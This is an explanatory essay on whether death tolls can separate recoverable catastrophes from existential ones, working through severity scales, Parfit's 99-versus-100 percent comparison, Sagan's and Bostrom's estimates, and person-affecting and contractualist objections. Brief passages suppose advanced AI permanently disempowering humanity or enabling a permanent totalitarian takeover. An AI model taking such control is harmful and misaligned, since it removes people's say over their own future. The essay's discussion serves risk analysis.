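# Whether casualty counts can distinguish mass-casualty disasters from existential catastrophe

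## Casualty counts, severity scales and existential catastrophe

A casualty count is the number of people an event kills or, where a source says so, the number it kills and seriously injures. Legislators, companies and designers of expert surveys often use these counts to grade disasters on a severity scale, which ranks outcomes by how bad they are, usually in bands of deaths or money lost. On some scales the top band has no upper limit, so it can include both a pandemic that kills a hundred million people and the death of every human being.

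People who study the worst disasters want to distinguish recoverable catastrophes from existential ones. Humanity can regain its long-term prospects after a recoverable catastrophe, however deadly, but it never does after an existential one, either because everyone is dead or because the survivors cannot recover them. They disagree about whether a death toll can mark the difference.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone, and thought that losing the last 1 percent would be worse than losing the first 99. Some disagree, holding that the deaths themselves make up most of the harm in either war. Others think the most important question is whether the loss is permanent, regardless of who lives or dies. A more practical view is that a low death threshold is enough for regulation.

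### Risk and severity

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The definition does not specify how to combine the two. Multiplying them is common, but a regulator could also set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability of harm of a stated severity.

Severity in this wide sense covers several things at once. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "scope" for the size of the group at risk and "intensity" for how badly each member would fare, with probability as a further dimension. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he kept the scheme but renamed intensity "severity", so his later use of the word is narrower than the AI Act's.

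A death toll measures the scope of only one harm. It leaves out people whom the event ruins or imprisons without killing, and it gives no information about the centuries after the deaths stop.

### Three uses of a death count

The same death count can serve as a trigger, a basis for ranking or a term in a sum.

A count used as a trigger makes a rule, duty or label apply once it reaches a set number, called a casualty threshold. Under the AI Act, a single death is enough to make an AI system's malfunction a "serious incident". Definitions of a global catastrophe also use thresholds, but much higher ones. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, notes that there is no single crisp definition and cites two proposals. One starts at 10 million lives or 10 trillion dollars of damage, the other at 10 percent of the world's population. With roughly eight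 billion people alive, 10 percent is about 800 million, eighty times the first figure. Both definitions give only a yes or no answer. An event that kills 11 million people and one that kills eight billion both cross the lower threshold, so the trigger alone cannot distinguish them.

Ranking events by deaths shows which killed more people but not how many more, and an open-ended top band doesn't even rank the events within it. Some authors therefore switch to a different criterion partway up the scale. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the harms AI might do, begin with harms to individuals and localities. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. The lower levels of their scale depend on how many people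 are affected, while the top level depends on whether humanity can recover.

Their 10 percent threshold also counts people affected, which is a looser test than counting people killed. They give the 1918 influenza pandemic as one historical example of a catastrophe, with 50 to 100 million deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports estimates from 17.4 million to 100 million, or between 1 and 5 percent of the people then alive, so the pandemic would not meet a threshold of 10 percent killed.

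To calculate expected deaths, an analyst multiplies the number of deaths an event would cause by its probability. A one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people and an 8 percent chance of killing 100 million both give 8 million expected deaths, so the two risks are equally serious by this method. The method assumes that value adds up across people, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Bostrom states this assumption for his own calculations. Someone who rejects it can still use death counts as triggers or rankings, but has no reason to rely on expected deaths.

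### What makes a catastrophe existential

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition is similar, referring to "premature extinction" and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the event itself rather than the risk of it.

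Neither philosopher mentions a number of deaths. Extinction satisfies both definitions because it closes off the future, and anything else that did so as thoroughly would satisfy them too.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone. That definition needs two changes. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be early extinction. *Homo sapiens* would also disappear if our descendants evolved enough for biologists to class them as a new species, even if nothing had gone wrong. Bostrom and Greaves therefore refer to intelligent life that originated on Earth. In discussions of casualty counts, it is enough to define human extinction as the death of every human being.

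Even after the repairs, Greaves finds the definition too narrow. She gives cases that people who study existential risk worry about just as much:

- A nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people born afterwards live very badly.
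- Extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any nearer.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with an intact but terrible civilisation.

In an unrecoverable collapse, the world loses civilisation permanently. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a catastrophe that destroys civilisation and damages the environment so badly that people can never rebuild and must live as foragers from then on.

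Permanent disempowerment is the irreversible loss of humanity's influence over its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Ord explained the idea to Fitch using the example of chimpanzees, which are fairly intelligent but whose fate depends on what humans do. He asked whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside AI systems with greater cognitive abilities. Grey and Segerie list permanent disempowerment by advanced AI as an existential risk, along with extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

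Bostrom's 2013 classification of existential catastrophes includes some less dramatic cases. In one, which he calls plateauing, progress levels off permanently, somewhat above today's level but far below what is possible. This could happen without a disaster or any deaths. In another, machines without consciousness replace human beings and build a rich civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy it.

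The definitions also exclude some terrible events. Ord excludes new dark ages because humanity could recover from them. In 2002, Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He added that the label does not mean such events are acceptable or not very serious.

Establishing whether a loss is permanent is harder than counting deaths. Greaves imagines an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks very likely to last forever. An observer soon afterwards might naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but could not be certain, since the regime might yet fall. If the definition requires that the value of the future is actually lost, observers can tell only from later events whether the takeover qualifies. The risk is easier to discuss in advance, because it is enough that a takeover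 would probably be permanent.

The label "existential catastrophe" also does not specify how bad an event is. Bostrom states that his definition does not require the event to be bad all things considered, and Greaves points out that some ethical theories do not imply that early extinction would be enormously bad.

### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

Bostrom's first grid, from 2002, sorted harms into six boxes by the size of the group affected (personal, local or global) and the intensity of the harm (endurable or terminal). A terminal harm annihilates its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so it need not involve death. A lifetime prison sentence can be terminal for a single person, as can permanent enslavement for a people. Existential risks were those both global and terminal.

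The 2013 version of the scale has three main levels of severity, which are imperceptible, endurable and "crushing". A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Among personal harms, losing one hair is imperceptible, having a car stolen is endurable, and a fatal car crash is crushing. Genocide is also crushing, but its scope is local rather than personal.

The larger change is to scope, where Bostrom added two levels above "global". A trans-generational harm affects humanity for many generations, and a pan-generational harm affects all, or almost all, future generations. Existential risks are now those whose harm is at least crushing in severity and at least pan-generational in scope. A short-lived global tyranny, one of the examples in the grid, therefore doesn't qualify, however many people suffer under it.

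The new steps distinguish harm to every member of a population from harm to the population itself, a difference the word "everyone" can obscure. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), uses ageing as an example. Ageing affects every person and will kill most of the people now alive, but the human population does not itself grow old and die, because new people keep being born. According to the essay, Bostrom extended his grid because of this difference between a lineage and its members.

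A death count can place an event on the scope axis anywhere from personal to global, but no higher, because an event cannot kill more people than are alive. How many later generations suffer depends on what happens after the deaths.

### Three imagined outcomes

A pandemic that killed 100 million people, the highest estimate for the 1918 flu, would kill a little over 1 percent of today's population of eight billion. If hospitals failed and economies shrank, but the world returned to its earlier course after some decades, the pandemic would be a global, endurable harm on Bostrom's 2002 grid. Bostrom notes that the Spanish flu and both world wars are barely visible on a graph of world population over the last century.

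Now imagine extinction. Every human being dies, about eight billion people, and no one is born afterwards.

In the last case, nobody dies. People hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take any of them back. They and their descendants go on living, but humans have no further say in their future, and most of its potential is lost. This is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. It is harder to place on the 2013 grid if daily life stays comfortable, because "crushing" there refers to death or quality of life, whereas the definition refers to lost potential.

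The table applies the three uses of a death count to each outcome. The probability of one in a thousand is only illustrative, and is the same for all three outcomes so that they can be compared.

| Use of the count | Pandemic, then recovery | Extinction | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 million | about 8 billion | 0 |
| Trigger at 10 million deaths | crossed | crossed | not crossed |
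| Trigger at 10 percent of the population | not crossed | crossed | not crossed |
| Ranking by deaths | middle | highest | lowest |
| Scale with a top band of "10 million or more" | top band | top band | below every band that requires a death |
| Expected deaths at a probability of 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 8 million | 0 |

The lower trigger groups the pandemic with extinction, while the higher one separates them. However, a plague that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would also cross the higher trigger. A ranking puts extinction above the pandemic without showing by how much, and the banded scale shows no difference between them. The sum rates extinction as eighty times as serious as the pandemic, which is the ratio of the two death tolls.

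The loss of control gets the lowest rating in every row. Raising its probability does not change the expected death toll, because any probability multiplied by zero deaths is zero.

Bostrom counts the value that would have come to exist without the catastrophe, including the lives of people not yet born, rather than the number of deaths. By this measure, extinction is a far greater loss than eight billion lives, and a catastrophe that kills nobody can be a comparable loss. This result depends on his assumption that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whether the person already exists or would only come to exist later.

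## The view that the last one percent is the greatest loss

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He considered each outcome worse than the one before and asked which of the two steps is larger. He thought most people would choose the step from peace to the 99 percent war, but he believed that the step from 99 to 100 percent is "very much greater". Researchers have since asked whether laypeople do choose the first step, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019).

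The final increment is the difference in badness between a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. It looks small in a death count. If 8.2 billion people are alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them kills about 8.12 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills another 82 million.

### What the ranking assumes

Parfit supports his ranking by pointing out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the history we know may be a tiny fraction of the whole. He writes that if the whole history lasted a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed. Five thousand years out of a billion is about 0.4 seconds. The 99 percent war would interrupt this history near its start, whereas a war that killed everyone would end it.

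The argument also needs a premise that Parfit leaves unstated: the survivors of the 99 percent war could rebuild. If they died out a few years later, humanity would lose its future in both wars, and the difference between them would be little more than the remaining deaths. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of a podcast interview with a philosopher who studies extreme risks, includes the premise explicitly. In its version, the remaining 1 percent eventually restore civilisation to an equivalent level. It is uncertain whether real survivors would manage this, but the argument is easiest to follow if recovery is certain.

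Humanity could also die out early, while the planet is still habitable. Parfit allows for this by writing that the past "may be" only a tiny fraction of human history. One way to handle the uncertainty is to estimate an expected duration. Hear This Idea reports an estimate by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who gives humanity at least a 1 percent chance of surviving another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion years, presumably by settling space. Multiplying 1 percent by 1 percent by 100 trillion gives an expected 10 billion years. Nearly all of that figure comes from a one in ten thousand chance of an extremely long future, so anyone who thinks the chance is much smaller will get a much shorter expected duration.

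Finally, the view depends on future lives being good on the whole, because a future that consisted only of misery would be no loss. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, the philosopher James Fanciullo (2024) illustrates the loss with a past example. If humanity had ended in 1900, the world would have lost everything good that has come from the people who have lived since then. Extinction now would likewise prevent everything good that would come from future people. He thinks few people would reject this reasoning, although they disagree about what makes the future good.

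### Happiness, science, art and moral progress

Parfit expected two very different groups to accept his ranking. One is classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. For utilitarians, it would be bad because it would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. Their position is a form of the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. On this view, losing happiness because nobody is born to enjoy it is as bad as losing the same amount because someone dies.

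The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts and moral progress towards a just world-wide community. Extinction would prevent all further achievement in these areas, and Parfit thought the highest achievements would come in future centuries. His main example was his own subject, non-religious ethics. He argued that few people had studied it systematically before about 1960, so it was the least advanced of the arts and sciences and possibly the one with the most progress ahead of it.

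The appeal to ideal goods has an advantage over the appeal to happiness because it does not require an estimate of how many people will ever live. A war followed by recovery delays scientific discoveries and probably destroys some existing work, but extinction prevents the discoveries altogether. However, these achievements are hard to compare with deaths. Someone may value science and art highly and still think that the violent deaths of eight billion people are worse than the loss of every future discovery. Members of Parfit's second group do not face this difficulty, because they already believe that the highest achievements matter most.

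In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), the philosophers Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek describe a way of using both grounds at once. They argue that future lives would add to many different values that moral theories might recognise. A person who is unsure which theory is correct, but gives some credence to any of these values, therefore has reason to give great weight to the loss of so many lives.

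### Sagan's and Bostrom's estimates

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) had put a number on the loss from extinction a year before Parfit's book, in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*. The essay discussed new calculations of nuclear winter, which suggested that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would bring months of extreme cold and darkness, probably destroying almost all farming in the Northern Hemisphere. Until then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for a nuclear war, but Sagan now thought that everyone on Earth could die.

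Some people had argued that the difference between a nuclear war that killed several hundred million people and one that killed everyone was only a factor of ten. Sagan thought it was considerably greater, because looking only at the people who die in the war "conceals its full impact". If he had to express extinction in numbers, he would include the people in future generations who would never be born.

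Sagan's calculation assumes that the population stays at its present size, that people live about 100 years on average, and that humanity lasts about ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes, so his total of 500 trillion people yet to come implies a population of about five billion. He concluded that the stakes are a million times greater for extinction than for a war that kills hundreds of millions.

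The factor of one million does not apply directly to Parfit's wars, because Sagan's smaller war kills roughly a tenth of the population and he does not discuss one that kills nearly everybody. He also mentions measures of the loss other than unborn people, namely culture and science, the planet's evolutionary history, and what our ancestors' lives meant for later generations.

Other writers on nuclear weapons at the time objected to comparisons that considered only the present generation. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) discussed the Cold War question of whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under communism or to die in a nuclear war. He thought the question was too narrow, perhaps mainly because it ignored the effects of nuclear war on future generations.

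Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2013, using Parfit's billion years in place of Sagan's ten million. He assumed that the Earth could sustain at least one billion people throughout that time, which gives at least 10^16 lives of about a century each. This is twenty times Sagan's total, because the period is a hundred times as long and the population a fifth as large. Bostrom considered it his most conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Another of his estimates, which includes such minds, is at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

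Bostrom then used the lower figure, 10^16 lives, to value small reductions in risk. By this method, lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, is worth as much as saving 100 million lives for certain. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, though he offered this as a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral aims.

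One can accept Parfit's ranking and still reject this conclusion. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) agrees that, measured in years of human life, losing the last one percent is a vastly greater loss than the 99 percent war. He disputes how the usual argument gets from that ranking to a decision. It multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results, but Pettigrew thinks moral choices should also reflect aversion to risk. Efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one slightly more likely, and a sufficiently risk-averse person might prefer extinction to that gamble. He expects many readers to find this result troubling. His objection concerns how to choose between risks, so it does not affect which loss is greater once a war has happened.

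### The arithmetic with certain recovery

Parfit's ranking holds only if the future is large enough. Let N be the number of people alive now and F the value of the future that extinction would destroy, measured in present lives. Suppose for now that the survivors of a war that kills 99 percent of people are certain to recover that whole future.

- Peace preserves N + F.
- The 99 percent war preserves 0.01N + F.
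- Extinction preserves nothing.

The loss from the 99 percent war is the difference between the first two lines, or 0.99N. F cancels out because humanity has the same future in both cases. The final increment is what extinction takes from the survivors and their descendants, or 0.01N + F. It is the larger of the two losses when

0.01N + F > 0.99N, and therefore when F > 0.98N.

With a world population N of 8.2 billion, 0.98N is about 8.04 billion. If every future life counts as much as a present one, losing the last one percent is therefore worse than losing the first 99 percent when it also prevents about 8 billion future lives. A population of constant size replaces itself roughly once in a lifetime, so humanity would need to last only about one more lifetime at its present size to reach that number.

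This is far less than either Sagan or Bostrom expected. The table gives the final increment for several values of F, with N fixed at 8.2 billion. The 99 percent war kills 8.12 billion people in every case.

| Value of the lost future (F) | Final increment | Final increment divided by the loss from the 99 percent war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 million | about 0.01 |
| 8.04 billion | 8.12 billion | 1 |
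| 500 trillion, from Sagan | about 500 trillion | about 62,000 |
| 10^16, from Bostrom | about 10^16 | about 1.2 million |

The ranking therefore depends much less on the length of the future than the large estimates might suggest. If the true figure were a thousandth of Sagan's, the loss from the death of the last one percent would still be about 62 times the loss from the death of the first 99 percent. The ranking reverses only for someone who thinks the future will be very short, its lives will be barely good, or the lives of people not yet born count for little or nothing.

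Even on the generous assumption that recovery is certain, rebuilding takes time, and fewer people live during those centuries than would have lived in peace. Pettigrew includes this loss in the toll of the 99 percent war by counting years of life. In his example, the war reduces the population from 8 billion to 80 million, and it recovers to a stable 10 billion within at most a thousand years. He puts the loss at just under 8,000 billion years of human life, in effect treating the population as if it stayed at 80 million for the full thousand years. Extinction would eliminate nearly all of the 10 billion billion years of life that humanity could otherwise have had, so the additional loss from killing the last one percent is more than a million times the loss from the war.

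Slow recovery increases how long humanity's future must be for the loss of the last one percent to be the greater one. On Pettigrew's figures, human history would have to continue for about 1,800 years after the war, with the first thousand spent rebuilding. That is much longer than one lifetime but negligible compared with a billion years.

### Where the loss jumps

These sums also show how a death count misrepresents the loss if Parfit is right. Suppose the share of people killed rises one percentage point at a time. Each point adds 82 million deaths. Up to 99 percent, each point also adds 82 million lives to the total loss, but the last point adds the future lives, F, as well. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the last point is about 120 million times as bad as any other.

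A severity scale with bands in powers of ten makes the change even harder to see. Going from 99 to 100 percent multiplies the number of deaths by about 1.01, which is less than 0.005 orders of magnitude, so the two wars would almost certainly fall in the same band. Sagan's opponents were using this kind of scale when they said that extinction was only one order of magnitude worse than a war with several hundred million deaths.

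Using narrower bands for the highest death tolls would not reliably solve the problem. The future is lost when the last group capable of rebuilding dies, and nobody knows how large that group must be. If 10,000 people were enough, they would make up about 0.0001 percent of the present population, and a toll rounded to the nearest million would be the same whether they lived or died. To know whether humanity still had a future, an observer would have to find out who was left and what they could do.

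### Humanity as something valuable in itself

So far, most of the jump has come from adding up future lives, but some philosophers think extinction would be a special loss for a different reason. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that others will survive them.

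In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick gives one explanation of why this matters. He contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. The first is to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. Frick develops the second, which is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value. Fanciullo explains that Frick puts humanity in the same class as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Valuing such a thing properly includes being disposed to preserve it.

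On Frick's account, the loss jumps in the right place, between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone, because humanity still exists after the first, though in a terrible state. His argument therefore appeals to people who agree that extinction is uniquely bad but doubt that anyone loses out by never being born. Frick himself denies that a person can have an interest in being brought into existence.

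Beard and Kaczmarek broadly accept Frick's positive suggestion, but they think he dismisses the unborn too quickly. They draw on Parfit's last paper, in which he argued that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it is not better for them than never existing. If so, failing to create a happy person can count as failing to benefit someone, even though it burdens nobody. On their view, extinction could be bad both because it forfeits future lives and because it destroys something valuable in itself.

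Leaving future lives aside, however, Parfit's ranking holds only if humanity itself has enough value. Let H be that value, measured in present lives. If humanity survives the 99 percent war with its value intact, the loss from that war is 0.99N, as before, and killing the last one percent adds a loss of 0.01N + H. The added loss is larger only if H is greater than 0.98N. On Frick's argument alone, then, humanity would have to be worth more than about 8 billion present lives.

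Humanity could have final value without being worth that much. The comparison with art gives some reason for doubt, since many people who think a great painting is valuable in itself would not let anyone die to save it. A defender could answer that humanity must be worth far more than any painting or culture because it produces all the paintings and cultures there will ever be. But most of that extra value lies in what humanity will go on to do, so this answer depends on the future achievements in Parfit's second ground.

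Fanciullo asks how much value humanity adds beyond the welfare of the people in it. He thinks extinction would clearly be better than an endless series of generations whose lives are all miserable. He expects Frick's supporters to agree, and to prefer extinction even if every life were just barely not worth living, but to prefer survival if every life were just barely worth living. He then imagines changing the lives one at a time, so that a population of slightly bad lives gradually becomes one of slightly good lives. If humanity has a fixed value of its own, at some point survival will count as better than extinction even though the lives are still bad on balance. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and argues that Frick's supporters can avoid it only by setting arbitrary limits on when humanity's own value counts. He concludes that the reasons to prevent extinction come from the welfare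 of future lives alone.

His argument does not show that H, the value of humanity itself, is too small for Parfit's ranking. Frick's supporters would concede only that H is less than the combined badness of an endless series of slightly bad lives, and that badness might be far greater than the value of the 8 billion present lives. They still lack a positive reason to think that H is large enough for that ranking. Frick's argument can explain why the last deaths are different in kind from the others, but it cannot establish that they are the greater part of the loss unless future lives or achievements count as well.

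It is also somewhat unclear where Frick's jump occurs. According to the paper *‘Humanity’*, which examines what the word means, Frick asks what the survival of humanity amounts to but gives no positive answer. In a passage that Fanciullo quotes, Frick does say that humanity's value gives us a reason to ensure that it survives "in a flourishing state", not that it "grimly soldiers on". A few thousand people permanently on the edge of starvation would keep the species alive without meeting that description. If flourishing is part of what makes humanity worth preserving, much of its value could be gone before the last person dies.

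## The view that the deaths themselves are most of the loss

Parfit's ranking holds only if people who do not yet exist, or what they would achieve, count for a great deal. Many people doubt that they do. Someone who dies in a nuclear war loses decades of life and everything they had planned to do, while someone who is never conceived has no life or plans to lose. If only the victims' losses matter, F is zero, and the first 99 percent of deaths are together 99 times as bad as the last 1 percent.

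If the deaths themselves were most of the loss, a casualty count would measure most of what is at stake. It would still be crude, because it treats a child's death and a ninety-year-old's alike and leaves out the harm to the bereaved. But the loss would not jump when the count reached everyone alive, because the last million deaths would be about as bad as any other million.

### Losses to people who never exist

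This position usually rests on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist whatever we choose. In its simple form, the view implies that a couple would make nothing worse by having a child whose life would be unbroken agony, because the child would exist only if they chose to have it. Hardly anyone can accept that. A better version has to count the miserable child's suffering without counting the happiness that a child would miss by never existing.

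In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, the philosopher Melinda Roberts (2025) defends a version of this view in a reply to Jeff McMahan. McMahan believes that human extinction would be the worst practically possible outcome and wants to explain why. He uses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which everyone alive could take a pill that makes their own life as good as possible but leaves them infertile, so that humanity ends with the present generation.

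Roberts adds numbers to the case. If many people refuse the pill, everyone alive has a wellbeing of 8 and a great many future people have 10. If everyone takes it, the people alive have 10 and there are no future people. The pill kills nobody, so the casualty count is zero. McMahan still thinks things would be worse if everyone took it. Since that outcome is better for everyone who exists, he concludes that the explanation for why it is worse must refer to the people who could have had good lives and never will.

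Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sake, whether or not they ever exist, and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it. She disagrees with him about whether all their losses matter too. According to her "loss distinction thesis", a person's loss in an outcome counts against that outcome only if the person exists in it at some time.

On Roberts's view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the outcome where it suffers, but the loss to a happy child who is never conceived counts for nothing. Nothing counts against taking Glover's pill either, since everyone who exists afterwards is as well off as they could have been. Roberts calls her position restricted neutrality, meaning that extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better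 nor worse. The neutrality is restricted because creating additional people with mediocre lives can make things worse if they could have had better ones.

McMahan objects that this is inconsistent, because if a miserable child's interests give us a reason not to create it, a happy child's interests should give us a reason to create it. Roberts replies that the two cases differ in the way her thesis describes, and that McMahan begs the question if he assumes the thesis is false. She does not claim to have proved the thesis, but supports it by appealing to the expectation that people need not have children but must treat well any they do have.

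That expectation may have another explanation. Beard and Kaczmarek, discussing a similar argument by Frick, suggest that people excuse couples from having children at least partly because they think couples should decide this for themselves. If so, the intuition is about parents' freedom much more than about whether a missed life is a loss.

McMahan's other objection is harder to answer. He imagines that we could populate a distant planet, where it is statistically certain that most people would have good lives and a smaller number would have bad ones. If the good lives count for nothing and the bad ones count in full, it seems that we must leave the planet empty. Roberts finds this result suspect too. She considers each future inhabitant's prospects before anyone knows how their life will go. Each has a very good chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one, and parents are permitted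 to take a gamble like that on behalf of a child who already exists. She concludes that populating the planet is permissible, but she still ranks the populated planet as a worse outcome than the empty one, because miserable people live on it.

Any real human future would also contain some miserable people, so by the same reasoning humanity's survival would be a worse outcome than a painless extinction, although we would be free to choose survival. The view might even reverse the order of Parfit's two wars. If the survivors of the 99 percent war had descendants who lived in misery for centuries, the descendants' suffering would count against that war, but the good lives that came later would not count in its favour. With enough misery, the 99 percent war would be worse than the war that killed everyone, despite killing 82 million fewer people. A death count would not reflect this, so even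 a person-affecting view supports the count only as an approximation.

McMahan also faces a difficulty, which he admits in a passage that Roberts quotes. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If the reason to create a well-off person is much stronger, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. Enough weak reasons could still add up to a strong one, but Roberts objects to this as well. She asks whether creating twenty happy children could make up for ruining the life of one two-year-old, and if not, how many would.

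### What we could justify to each person

Contractualists reach a similar conclusion by asking what people can justify to one another, instead of which outcome is worse. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that Scanlon allows people to reject a principle only for reasons that an individual has, which exclude the impersonal value of a large or flourishing population.

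The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this test to extinction. She considers four reasons it might be wrong: many people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would end, living people would suffer pain or early death, and living people would suffer psychologically. She accepts only the last two, which concern the living. She argues that we wrong people by failing to take their interests into account, and that interests count as burdens a principle would impose on someone. If we follow a principle that permits us not to create someone, that person never exists, so they bear no burden and we owe them no justification.

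She adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself. And if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do would wrong somebody, since nearly any act affects who is born later.

Her view is that extinction is wrong only because of what happens to people who are alive. This supports casualty counts less than it might seem to, because Scanlon's test compares individuals' objections one at a time. Each person's objection to dying in a war is the same whether the war kills a thousand people or eight billion, so a contractualist who wants to call the larger war a greater wrong needs a further principle for combining objections. Beard and Kaczmarek note that the theory has difficulty weighing different goods against one another in many cases, not just those involving future people.

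They reply to Finneron-Burns that a missed benefit can count as well as a burden. The reason to create someone comes from the outcome in which the person exists and is glad to be alive, so we do not need to imagine a complaint from someone who does not exist. They also consider a child whose life would be miserable. Finneron-Burns would presumably agree that creating this child wrongs it, and if so, we cannot disregard a harm or benefit merely because it comes from being created.

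Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that the claims of possible people could have lower priority than those of actual people, which would avoid the result that we constantly wrong the unborn. They concede that none of this forces a contractualist to change her mind, and they regard her position as legitimate. Their suggestion leaves open how much lower the priority should be. With Sagan's 500 trillion future lives, the last one percent would remain the greater loss even if each future life counted a fifty-thousandth as much as a present one. The deaths are most of the loss only if the claims of the unborn weigh almost nothing or those of the living always come first.

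### Equivalence views and further-loss views

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, divides views on the ethics of extinction into two kinds. Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad or as wrong as the way it comes about. If everyone dies in a war, extinction is as bad as the deaths and suffering of that war, and if it harmed no one, there would be nothing wrong with it. Further-loss views hold that there is an additional loss because humanity no longer exists.

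Finneron-Burns holds an equivalence view. Roberts is close to one, since she thinks extinction makes no difference when other things are equal. Parfit, Sagan, Bostrom, Frick, McMahan, Beard and Kaczmarek all hold further-loss views. How an author is classified can depend on what they mean by "humanity" and "extinction". *‘Humanity’* quotes Torres's remark that both words have several equally legitimate definitions.

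Torres asks whether there is a further loss beyond the deaths, but casualty counts also raise the question of how large that loss is. Someone who thought humanity's future was worth one billion present lives would accept that there is a further loss, yet would agree with Finneron-Burns that the deaths are by far the greater part of the total. The same is true of anyone who agrees with Frick that humanity is valuable for its own sake but thinks the deaths of billions of people matter more.

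### Paying to protect the people alive now

Governments already leave future people out when they put a value on saving lives. In an example from the philosopher John Broome that Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, officials who consider making a road safer count the lives they expect to save but ignore the descendants those people will have, even though the descendants' total wellbeing would be far greater. Frick takes this as evidence that we are neutral about adding people to the world. Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that we ignore the descendants because we know so little about them. We also ignore descendants who would have bad lives, and neutrality about adding happy people would not justify that.

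In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same official method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of at least 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. This gives an American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

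They propose a ten-year programme for the United States that would cost less than 400 billion dollars. Their itemised costs come to about 320 billion, nearly all of it for defence against pandemics, including a network that would monitor waterways and sewage for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would take up to 10 billion. They calculate the benefit in five steps:

1. The programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
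2. A global catastrophe would kill at least five billion out of fewer than nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life, using what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, at 7 million dollars or more. At 7 million each, the lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
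5. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to 646 billion.

About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if future generations do not matter.

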